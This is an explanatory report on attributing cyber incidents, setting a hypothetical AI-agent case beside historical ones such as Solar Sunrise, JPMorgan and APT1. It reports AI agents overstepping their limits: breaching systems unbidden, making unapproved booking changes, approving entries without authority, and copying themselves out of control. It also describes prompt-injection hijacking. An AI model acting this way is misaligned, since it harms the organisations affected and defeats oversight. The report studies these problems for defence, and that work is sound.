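# How governments would tell a hostile AI from a foreign state, criminals or a malfunction

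## What investigators have to tell apart

Attribution means deciding who or what caused an incident in a computer system. Intruders seldom identify themselves, and governments cannot choose a sensible response without some idea of the cause. For years the candidates were a foreign state, criminals or an ordinary fault. AI agents are now another possible cause. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) records that in 2026 such agents broke into the systems of real organisations without being told to.

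In a hypothetical case, a government data portal lists the companies licensed to import medicines. On a Monday morning, an official finds forty entries that nobody in the department authorised. According to the access log, a valid staff account created all forty within eleven minutes on Saturday night. The employee who normally uses that account was at home.

A foreign state could have added the entries, either to give its front companies a lawful way of moving goods or to learn how long a false record survives. Investigators would then expect to find a stolen password, signs of the same visitor in other departments' systems, and no demand for money. Criminals would want to sell the licences, so the evidence should include a payment and probably involve the forty companies. An ordinary fault could also have created the entries without anyone intending it. For example, when a contractor moves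 the database to a new server, a script could replay a file of old test records under whichever account ran it last and restore forty dead applications.

The remaining explanation is that an AI agent acted without being told to. The department may use an agent to reduce its backlog of applications, and that agent may have approved forty that it had no authority to approve. The agent may also belong to someone outside the department. For example, a company may have asked its AI assistant to renew a licence, and when the online form rejected the request, the assistant found another way to get the entry made.

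In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Lin says investigators have two jobs when a computer does something it should not. They must separate accident from deliberate harm and, where the harm was deliberate, separate the person who appears responsible from the person who is. In his example, network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted a colleague's spreadsheet. The supervisor may be lying or forgetful, someone may have tricked her, or an intruder may have used her machine.

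An AI agent acting on its own fits badly into that scheme. No person intended the harm, so it is not foul play in Lin's sense. Yet the agent picked a target and worked out the steps, which a faulty migration script does not do. Lin allowed that the perpetrator of an intrusion might be a computer program, but he meant one "set by someone to run autonomously", with a human purpose still behind it.

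### Machine, operator, responsible party

Lin's essay is useful mainly because it separates three questions people may mean when they ask "who did this?" They may be asking which machine carried out the intrusion, which human started it, or which party is ultimately to blame, meaning the government, gang or employer that human acted for.

An example from Lin shows how much the answers can differ. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man called George is controlling from a computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about activity at the San Francisco site. Tracing the machines leads to Arkansas and then Greece, while identifying the human leads to George. Lin thinks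 one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that no amount of technical evidence would decide among them, because the choice depends on law and policy.

What investigators need to identify depends on their purpose. An administrator watching files disappear needs to identify the machine deleting them and cut it off, whether or not its owner is innocent. A prosecutor needs to identify the person who carried out the attack. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to identify the party responsible, since whoever hired the attacker can hire someone else.

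With AI agents, the middle level needs a wider name because there may have been nobody at a keyboard. This report uses "operator" to mean the person or organisation that deployed the agent, whether or not they wanted what it did. In the portal case, the machine level covers the computer, the staff account and the AI model that produced the entries. The operator might be the department itself, a licence applicant, a criminal or an intelligence officer.

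Finding that an AI carried out an attack settles attribution only at the machine level. A state or a criminal can direct an AI agent, an outsider can take over somebody else's agent, and an agent can malfunction with nobody behind it. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had dealt with many intrusions involving AI attack tools, including platforms called Artex and Cairn. Investigators who recognise Artex in a log can identify the software but not who started it. Even a fully automated attack can have people behind it. In November 2026, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google's threat analysts described an attack that people had launched but an AI system carried out by itself. The description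 "Russian-speaking" does not establish whether those people worked for a state, for a gang or for themselves.

Banks wrote in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* (2019) that the most advanced states no longer had much difficulty identifying the machines behind an intrusion, but that the people and governments responsible remained hard to establish. AI has made part of the machine-level work hard again, because an investigator can find the right computer and still not know whether a person, a conventional program or an AI model was choosing the commands. Egan and Nie pointed out in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) that the US government had no systematic way of telling AI-driven attacks from conventional ones.

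Linking the agent to its operator is a separate problem. It is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the company hosting the AI model, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026). The victim sees the harmful actions but not the customer account behind them. The hosting company has logs tied to that account, but it sees only the requests to its model and not what the agent did elsewhere, so neither can make the link alone. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, there is no hosting company to ask.

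If the agent had no instructions to do harm, even a complete trace does not settle who is to blame. It could be the operator who deployed the agent or the company that built the model, among others. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that lawyers and legislators were still debating which US laws, if any, would make AI companies liable.

### Misaligned, hostile, misused, hijacked or faulty

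If the investigators establish that an AI agent wrote the forty entries, they then have to work out what kind of failure it was. The useful test is who, if anyone, had bad intentions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI risks this way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

An AI malfunction involves no bad intention. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Better information would have prevented the damage.

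Misuse occurs when a person or state directs an AI system to do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with the cyber agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a small example. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete files, so it does both, erasing the record of the insider's activity.

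In a hijacking, the agent's user is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from outside. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines it as an attacker inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, such as an email, a file or a web page. An applicant to the medicines register could hide a line of text in an uploaded document telling the department's agent to approve the application. A model's good record against known attacks does little to rule this out, because untried attacks may still work. When CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for a 2024 model that had resisted the old ones well, the success rate of the best attack rose from 11% to 81%.

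A misaligned AI pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention in August to an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system so as to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the classes and had approved none of this. (Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for cases where the AI "knowingly" causes harm its developer did not want, though they stretch "knowingly" a long way.)

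Nothing suggests that the gym assistant had any aim concerning the other customer, who was just in the way. A hostile AI is a misaligned AI whose aims set it against the people or state it harms. An agent that filled the medicines register with false entries to cripple the department would be hostile, while one that added the same entries to reduce a backlog would only be misaligned. The department would see the same forty rows in either case. For this reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid, who take a criminological approach, insist on keeping evidence that an agent acted separate from evidence of why it acted. They call the systems behind the 2026 breaches "deviant", meaning that the systems departed from rules and constraints. They avoid the word "criminal" because it implies an intent they do not attribute to the machines.

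Some of these causes are hard to tell apart in practice. When a coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, it may be pursuing an objective of its own or it may have misread the request. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collects public reports of AI misbehaviour, instructs its classifier to assume mundane error when in doubt. That rule is reasonable for now, but the study acknowledges that it will become less so as models improve, because it is less plausible that a more capable model misunderstood a simple instruction.

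Hijacking and misalignment are easy to confuse because the final action can look identical. The difference lies in what the agent read beforehand, which the logs may not contain. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoned material in a memory shared by several agents looked like misalignment of the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance says that an attacker who controls a trusted agent acts under that agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate. Investigators therefore can't use the valid staff account in the portal's records to rule anyone out. Shah and colleagues mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious human to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

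### What hangs on the answer

If a script caused the forty entries, the department repairs it and restores the register from a backup. If criminals did it, the police want warrants and bank records, and may want the department to leave things undisturbed while they watch. If an AI agent acted on its own, officials have to stop it at once, withdraw its credentials and tell its developer, because copies of the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. If someone hijacked the agent, stopping it leaves the attacker free to try another. If a foreign state was responsible, the government needs diplomats and may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's unlawful act. Banks explains that a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state itself breaks international law, even if its judgment was reasonable at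 the time. These responses are hard to combine, and officials in a 2025 exercise chose incompatible ones for different culprits.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and confidence

Investigators rarely find proof. They find clues, and three terms describe how clues ought to change a judgment.

A prior is the probability an investigator gives to an explanation before considering the evidence of the case. It should reflect how often that kind of event happens. Scripts often misfire and criminals steal passwords daily, so both explanations deserve a substantial prior when strange entries turn up in a register. The instruction in *Scheming in the wild* to assume error when in doubt is in effect a prior that favours error. The prior for an AI agent acting alone is unusually hard to set. The breaches of 2026 show that it should be above zero, but Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their record contains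 only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate.

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Forty complete entries in eleven minutes is far more probable if software made them than if a person typed them, so the speed is strong evidence of software. It gives almost no help in telling a spy's AI agent from a gang's or the department's own, because all of them work at that speed. Much of the evidence that first seems to point to a rogue AI has the same weakness, including noisy, careless traces. Otto's report on the Google case describes tools that sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, and people controlled those tools. A record showing that the department's agent had opened the same forty applications on Saturday night would do much more to distinguish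 between the agents.

Several weak clues can together be stronger evidence than any one of them. Lin compares them to radars that each show a faint target in the same place. Any one radar may be wrong, but they are unlikely to all be wrong. The comparison holds only if the clues are independent. Five clues from one log, which an intruder could have edited, are closer to a single clue.

A confidence level is an intelligence agency's statement of how well its sources and reasoning support a judgment. In the American guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question permits a solid answer, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious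 worries about their sources.

Confidence differs from probability, and readers of official statements often confuse the two. One American estimate judged "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in a nuclear weapon, meaning that the analysts thought it more likely than not but considered their evidence weak. By Monday afternoon, an investigator could judge, also with low confidence, that a foreign state was probably behind the medicines register incident. Whether that is good enough depends on what the government plans to do next. Under Lin's rule, the required confidence rises with the severity of the response and the power of the suspect. The department can therefore suspend the staff account on a hunch, but a minister who wants to accuse a major power will have to wait for stronger evidence.

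## 1998–2016: incidents blamed on states that were teenagers, criminals or faults

Several times between 1998 and 2016, officials or reporters suspected a foreign power or terrorists of intrusions carried out by teenagers or criminals. They also suspected that two equipment failures were attacks, while Iranian engineers mistook an attack for equipment failure. The cause of each incident eventually became known, so the first guess can be checked against it.

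### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

On the first Monday of February 1998, analysts at the US Air Force's computer monitoring centre in San Antonio saw warnings of intrusions into about half a dozen networks. They were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these followed a pattern, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The intruders seemed to come from Harvard, then from universities in Utah and Texas, and they always used the same flaw in Solaris, an operating system common at military sites. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1999 briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, they tested a server for the flaw, broke in, planted a program to gather data, and came back later to collect it.

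The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, eventually covered more than 500 military, civilian and private systems. Vatis (1999), then head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told the Senate in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment* that the intruders had entered at least 200 unclassified military systems, including some at seven Air Force bases.

US officials suspected Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. The United States was sending marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf in response. Investigators then found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified documents, describes Emirnet as one of the only internet gateways into Iraq. The targets also seemed consistent with an Iraqi attack, because the unclassified systems handled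 the logistics and accounts that the military needed to move its forces. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. Officials had also rehearsed a similar attack eight months earlier, in an exercise where a National Security Agency team played the attackers.

Accounts differ on how firmly officials believed the Iraqi explanation. The Register later wrote that Hamre and others became convinced of it. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports a more cautious account that Hamre gave in March 1998. He said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers" but could not be sure because of an overseas element. The 1999 briefing also ranks hackers as the most likely explanation, because the intruders had done no damage with their access and some of their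 behaviour resembled a hackers' game. It lists a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case. Both accounts date from after the FBI had found the culprits, so they may reflect hindsight. The FBI memo *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), written midway through the hunt, records the Defense Department's alarm at the "scale and timing" of the intrusions but names no suspect.

The Emirnet clue was weaker than it looked. The alarm centred on the Emirates, the one stop that matched the crisis, but the intruders' trail also ran through Germany, France, Taiwan and Israel, where one of the culprits lived. Hackers who want to hide their tracks use whatever machines they can get into, so a stop in the Emirates was not much more likely if Iraq was responsible than if it was not.

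Investigators found out who was responsible by tracing the connections back one machine at a time. This was slow because the law required a court order to trace an intruder beyond the nearest internet provider, and they sought nine such orders. Meanwhile, they kept the intruders busy by quietly blocking them from new sites and steering them towards ones they had already entered, where they could download only worthless material. Harvard, whose machines were on the route, gave investigators its system records, and a private individual whose computer the intruders had also used stopped it from automatically deleting old log entries.

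Investigators traced the hacking to a house in Cloverdale, a small town in northern California. Agents used evidence from a court-ordered wiretap to get search warrants, and on 25 February they searched the homes of two 16-year-old boys. Both confessed in front of their parents and gave information about an Israeli accomplice, according to FBI director Freeh's *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998). One of the boys, asked why he had done it, said it was for the power. On 18 March, Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, a teenager who called himself "The Analyzer". The Department of Justice's *Israeli Citizen Arrested in Israel for Hacking* (1998) reported no indication of a state-sponsored campaign.

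Investigators reached the Californians 23 days after the first warnings and Tenenbaum after 44. That was fast compared with the later cases, and the confessions left little room for doubt. Only a day after the searches, the Daily Mail's *Britons Hack Into Pentagon* (1998) blamed British hackers and reported that the CIA had feared they were agents of Saddam Hussein. Vatis concluded that investigators should not make assumptions until they have enough facts, but Hamre had to decide what to tell the president before anyone had those facts.

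### JPMorgan, 2014

In the summer of 2014 the American bank JPMorgan Chase discovered that intruders had broken into its network and taken contact details for 76 million households and about 7 million small businesses.

Early reports on the JPMorgan hack pointed to the Russian state. The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and the South China Morning Post noted that Russia had criticised JPMorgan in April for blocking a payment from one of its embassies. Sources close to the investigation said the attackers had used servers favoured by Russian hackers. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers hit JPMorgan; FBI probing possible Russian government role* (2014) reported that the thieves had got through several layers of security, which experts considered far beyond the ability of ordinary criminals. It also reported that investigators had not ruled out criminals, and some analysts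 doubted the link to sanctions from the start.

After the 2014 data breach at JPMorgan Chase, President Obama wanted to know whether it was "plain old theft" or retaliation by Vladimir Putin. His advisers could not say, according to Business Standard's *Obama had security fears on JPMorgan data breach*. The case was confusing partly because no money was missing and the bank saw no unusual fraud. The intruders had taken only names, addresses and phone numbers, which made ordinary theft seem less likely. In early October, officials still suspected at least some state approval, as The Washington Times (2014) reported. Within about two weeks, the FBI and the Secret Service had ruled out the Russian government and blamed cybercriminals, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Investigators Rule Out Russian Cyberattack on Chase Bank* (2014).

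American prosecutors explained the missing fraud in November 2015, when they charged two Israelis, Gery Shalon and Ziv Orenstein, and an American, Joshua Aaron. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General and Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announce Charges*, prosecutors said that the gang wanted the contact details so that it could promote shares. It bought cheap shares, recommended them to people on the stolen lists, and sold when the price rose. Shalon had boasted about the scheme in messages to the hacker. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges 3 in ‘Securities Fraud on Cyber Steroids’ Scheme* (2015), investigators had also linked him to a server in Egypt used in the attack, because whoever rented it had given one of his usual aliases.

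The hacker turned out to be Andrei Tyurin, a Russian from Moscow. Georgia extradited him in 2018, and he pleaded guilty in September 2019, more than five years after the breach. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Hacker Pleads Guilty For Involvement In Massive Network Intrusions* states that he worked at Shalon's direction. The trail led to computers in Egypt and elsewhere. The early suspicion was partly right, since the hacker was Russian, as the clues suggested, but the party responsible was a fraud business run by an Israeli.

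Some doubt about Russia's role remained after the arrests. American spy agencies suspected that Russian intelligence had tried to recruit Tyurin, and some of JPMorgan's security staff feared he was passing on what he learned about the bank's weaknesses. The FBI nevertheless concluded that the operation was strictly criminal, according to a person familiar with the case quoted in Fortune's *Mystery JPMorgan Hacker Is in U.S. Hands. What Does He Know?* (2018).

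The argument from skill held up less well. Investigators found that the bank had neglected to add a second login check to one of its servers, and the intruders had apparently got in through that server. The Star's *JPMorgan data breach entry point identified* (2014) called the weak spot very basic.

### TalkTalk, 2015

TalkTalk, a British phone and internet company, discovered in October 2015 that someone had broken into its website. At first, the company feared that the data of about four million customers was at risk.

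A group calling itself Islamic jihadists from Russia then claimed responsibility on Pastebin, a website where anyone can post text anonymously. A former police cybercrime specialist told the BBC that the attack appeared "at face value" to be Islamist cyberterrorism and was a matter of national security. The Independent reported that others were sceptical because the post gave few details of how the attackers had got in. Anyone could have written the post, so it was weak evidence that jihadists were involved. Details that only the intruder could know would have made it much stronger. TalkTalk's chief executive had also received a ransom demand, which suggested that the motive was money.

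Police arrested a 15-year-old boy in Northern Ireland on 26 October, days after TalkTalk disclosed the attack. By 4 November they had also arrested two 16-year-olds and a 20-year-old, according to *Third teen arrested over cyber attack on UK's TalkTalk* (2015). Later that month they detained an 18-year-old in Wales on suspicion of blackmail, as ISPreview's *South Wales Police Arrest TalkTalk’s Suspected Ransom Demander* (2015) reported.

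An arrest shows only whom the police suspect. The first admission in court came in November 2016, about 13 months after the TalkTalk attack, when a 17-year-old admitted hacking offences, two of them connected with the breach. Two men later pleaded guilty too. IT Pro's *TalkTalk hack* quotes a senior detective who credited digital forensics and "old-fashioned detective work".

### Dyn and Mirai, 2016

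On 21 October 2016, floods of junk traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that helped computers find the addresses of websites. For much of the day, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other large services.

Two weeks earlier, the US government had publicly accused Russia of hacking to interfere in the presidential election. Some commentators wondered whether Russia was practising for election day. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said within days that early signs suggested a state was not responsible, but he would not call that conclusive.

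Security companies quickly identified Mirai as the software behind much of the traffic. Mirai searched the internet for cameras, recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords and gathered them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one person can command. Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote it and pleaded guilty in December 2017 to crimes involving the original botnet, but prosecutors did not charge them with attacking Dyn. Jha had published Mirai's code about three weeks before that attack, so anyone could have copied it.

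In December 2020, a person who had been a minor in 2016 pleaded guilty in New Hampshire over that year's attack that disrupted Dyn. This person and others had built a botnet from a variant of Mirai. They wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline, but the damage to Dyn also took down many other services. Investigators had identified the software on the first day, but it took more than four years for someone who had used it to admit it in court.

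### Two faults that looked like attacks

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the control system's logs and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address in June. A state intelligence centre reported that a hacker had stolen passwords and destroyed the pump by switching the system on and off. When the report leaked, newspapers said the incident seemed to be the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

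The connection from Russia was made by a contractor who had helped to set up the control system. He was on a family holiday there in June when the utility asked him for help, and he logged in under his own name. The state's analysts reported an attack without telephoning him first, but the pump had broken on its own. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security examined the logs, spoke to the contractor and announced about two weeks after the failure that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

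The blackout of 14 August 2003 was far larger, cutting power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Many people first suspected terrorism, as the attacks of September 2001 were less than two years past. President Bush dismissed that idea the same day, but a group claiming links to al-Qaeda soon took credit, and a computer worm called Blaster had been spreading all week.

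The trouble started in Ohio, where power lines sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. A software bug had disabled the alarms in its control room, so the operators did not realise they were losing lines until the failure had begun to spread. A joint American and Canadian task force reconstructed the sequence from time-stamped records of each line and power station. It published its main findings after three months and its final report after nearly eight. Its security specialists looked separately for sabotage and for effects of the worm, and found no evidence that either had caused the blackout.

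### Stuxnet, an attack that looked like a fault

In 2009 and early 2010, an unusual number of centrifuges failed at Iran's Natanz plant, which used them to enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. Iranian engineers suspected bad parts, poor assembly or their own mistakes. This was reasonable because the centrifuges were an old design that often broke down.

The cause was Stuxnet, a program that altered the speed of the centrifuges while operators in the control room still saw normal readings. David Sanger of the *New York Times* later reported that its designers wanted the Iranians to blame themselves, and that they varied the attacks so that no two failures looked the same. In effect, the attackers exploited the engineers' expectation that a failure was probably an ordinary breakdown.

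A security company in Belarus found the program in June 2010 while investigating an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. Over the next few months, specialists in Germany and the United States analyzed the code and found that it would interfere only with a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which matched the one at Natanz. In November 2010, roughly a year and a half after the 2009 version began to spread, Iran's president admitted that software had damaged some centrifuges. Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had written the program, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

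### Comparing first suspicions with causes

| Incident | First suspicion | Cause | Evidence that settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Terrorists or a computer worm | Untrimmed trees and a software bug | Time-stamped grid records | 3 months to main findings |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | Traced connections, a wiretap, confessions | 23 days to the Californians, 44 to the Israeli |
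| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Faulty parts or staff errors | State sabotage, according to press accounts | Analysis of the code | About 18 months to Iran's admission |
| Illinois pump, 2011 | A hacker in Russia | Mechanical failure | Logs and an interview with the contractor | About 2 weeks |
| JPMorgan, 2014 | The Russian state | A stock-fraud gang | Messages, a rented server, a guilty plea | About 2 months to rule out Russia, 15 to charges |
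| TalkTalk, 2015 | Jihadists | Teenagers and young men | Forensics, police work, guilty pleas | Days to the first arrest, 13 months to the first plea |
| Dyn, 2016 | Russia | People trying to disrupt a gaming network | A guilty plea | 50 months |

In four of these cases, political tension led people to suspect a particular culprit: Iraq in 1998, terrorists in 2003, and Russia in 2014 and 2016. Tension is some evidence, since governments are more likely to attack in a crisis. But teenagers and criminals break into computers all year round, so some of their intrusions will coincide with a crisis by chance. Intelligence analysts have structured techniques meant to stop them from settling too early on the suspect in the news. After the breaches of 2026, that suspect could easily be a rogue AI. Tension does not explain every case, however. In Illinois, a Russian IP address was enough to prompt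 suspicion of Russia, and the claim that jihadists had attacked TalkTalk came from an anonymous post.

Fewer cases, mainly Solar Sunrise and JPMorgan, support the idea that people mistake skill for proof of a state. In both, observers seem to have judged the attackers partly by how far they got, which also depends on how well the victim was defended. The Solaris flaw used in Solar Sunrise was well known, and military administrators had been told two months earlier to fix it. Skill can still point to a state when it includes something that few others could obtain. The people who built Stuxnet knew the layout of one guarded Iranian plant, which a teenager with a downloaded tool would not have known.

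Officials sometimes ruled out a state long before they could name the culprit. They did so within about two months in the JPMorgan case, and Clapper tentatively did so within days of the attack on Dyn. Ruling out a state may be more urgent than naming the culprit when a government is deciding whether to retaliate.

These seven cases were chosen because the first suspicion was wrong, so they don't show how often first suspicions are wrong. A different selection would show hidden state involvement. Vatis's testimony describes a ring of West German hackers in the 1980s who turned out to be selling what they stole to the Soviet KGB. States have since posed as criminals or activists. The list also omits any mistake that nobody has yet corrected.

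## 2013–2020: how attribution became routine, and how long it takes

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly named the Chinese army unit that it believed had been spying on companies for years. Such accusations were unusual then but common within five years. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues reviewed 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 that the Council on Foreign Relations had listed as state-sponsored. Somebody had publicly named a culprit in 70 of them. Companies and news organisations did most of the naming, and governments took part in only 22 cases.

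By then, investigators in different companies and agencies used much the same methods and could often name a state within weeks. Governments usually took longer to do so publicly.

### From a log entry to a name

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, drew on interviews with investigators and divided attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts study how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational layer, they combine those findings with information about politics and the victims to develop rival explanations of the incident. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials test those explanations and decide who was responsible and why. An investigation can also start with an informant's tip, before anyone notices technical evidence. Conclusions usually become less certain from the technical layer to the strategic one, because investigators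 can often work out from files how someone broke in, but seldom why.

The technical work usually begins with an indicator of compromise, a trace of malicious activity that defenders can search for. It may be a network address, an email address, or a hash, which is a short code computed from a malicious program and used to recognise exact copies of it. It may also be a pattern of behaviour, such as deceptive emails to junior staff followed by remote logins to other machines. Behaviour tends to be the better guide, because an attacker can change an address or alter a file in minutes.

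Analysts then look at the infrastructure, the servers and domain names that the attackers use to send instructions. Attackers often reuse these to save money and effort, which lets analysts connect one intrusion to another. Rented servers are more useful to investigators than hijacked computers, which reveal little about the attackers, because hosting companies keep registration records like those that helped in the JPMorgan case.

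Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the habits by which analysts recognise an attacker, such as its choice of malware and the way it moves through a network. A shared tool is stronger evidence of a common attacker when few people have it. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared code that was not widely available. By contrast, *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) notes that hacking tools such as Mimikatz turn up in the operations of many groups.

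Language and working hours are weaker clues. The Russian security company Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, partly because it contained slang that non-native speakers would rarely use. US prosecutors noted that alleged Chinese army hackers had set their systems to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both kinds of evidence. Investigators still use such evidence to support what they already suspect, which is when a planted clue can mislead them most.

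Investigators often link a machine to a person through mistakes the hacker made. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. The researcher then found Chen's photo albums and used pictures of buildings, equipment and military hats in a folder labelled "office" to work out the location of a Chinese army unit's headquarters in Shanghai.

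The choice of victim also narrows the list of suspects. Thieves want card numbers, while anyone stealing military plans probably works for an intelligence agency. In 2014, Kaspersky exposed a spying operation whose software searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". This reasoning can mislead investigators, as it did in the JPMorgan case.

Intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages. In 1998 American officials discovered a long series of intrusions, code-named Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. A military task force joined the investigation in early 1999 and brought in intercepts, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed it to attribute the intrusions to the Russian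 government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with that much certainty.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, set out similar steps in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in September 2018. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* presents the guide as best practices for cases where information is incomplete or contradictory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), investigators first examine the attacker's methods and malware, then the infrastructure. They add what they know about intent and what outsiders have published, consider competing theories, and give a confidence level.

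In this scheme, the confidence level depends on how well rival explanations hold up. High confidence means that investigators have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible, and low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. These definitions are more demanding than the general definitions used in intelligence analysis that Lin quotes. They also make the result depend on which alternatives investigators consider, and in 2018 few would have considered an AI agent acting on its own.

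### APT1, 2013

Security companies call a group that runs long, organised campaigns an advanced persistent threat, or APT, and often give it a number. Mandiant's *APT1 Report* (2013) described one such group's intrusions against nearly 150 victims over seven years. The group kept reusing its servers and methods, so Mandiant could treat the intrusions as one campaign.

Mandiant traced the campaign to four large networks in Shanghai, two of them allocated directly to the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army was based. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, the unit required its staff to be trained in computer network operations and proficient in English, which suited a group that stole from English-speaking companies. Mandiant also described three of the hackers and, as Grindal and colleagues note, linked one of them, who called himself "Ugly Gorilla", to a real person named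 Wang Dong. The company had thus identified a source at each of Lin's levels: the control servers, Wang, and the Chinese army.

None of these clues would have been enough alone. Anyone can route an attack through Shanghai, and many people there speak English. But a foreign impostor would have had to keep up the pretence for seven years, across nearly 150 victims, and invent convincing identities for several Chinese hackers.

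Mandiant wrote that the only other plausible explanation was that a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had been running the same kind of campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* printed that passage beside a denial from the Chinese embassy, which said the origins of such attacks were extremely difficult to determine. Mandiant had picked an alternative that was easy to dismiss. A critic at the Internet Governance Project, a research group, accepted that the spying came from Pudong and probably had at least tacit government approval. He was not yet persuaded that Unit 61398 was behind it, because China, like the United States, has a military-industrial complex. A contractor near the base might have left much the same evidence.

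In May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report, American prosecutors charged Wang and four other men as officers of the unit. Rid and Buchanan observe that the indictment contained less forensic detail than the report. APT1's activity stopped for 41 days after the report came out, then stayed below its usual level for almost four more months. The drop in activity suggests that Mandiant had found a real and centrally managed operation, though a contractor would have had the same reason to stop.

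### TV5Monde, 2015

On the evening of 8 April 2015, attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. Its website and social media pages showed messages from a group calling itself the "CyberCaliphate", which professed loyalty to Islamic State. Jihadist gunmen had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, and Islamic State sympathisers using the CyberCaliphate name had already taken over an American military Twitter account. Paris prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

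Two months later, the French magazine *L'Express* reported that investigators suspected Russian hackers. The security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website used the same block of network addresses, registrar and name server as APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The jihadist messages were as weak a clue as the TalkTalk post, but investigators could compare the website's hosting with what was already known about APT28.

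The shared servers left some doubt about who was responsible. Trend Micro, another security company, pointed out that two unconnected intruders might have been inside TV5Monde at once, or that the Russians might have passed their access to someone else. The French government attributed the sabotage to the GRU in April 2025, ten years after the broadcast failed.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

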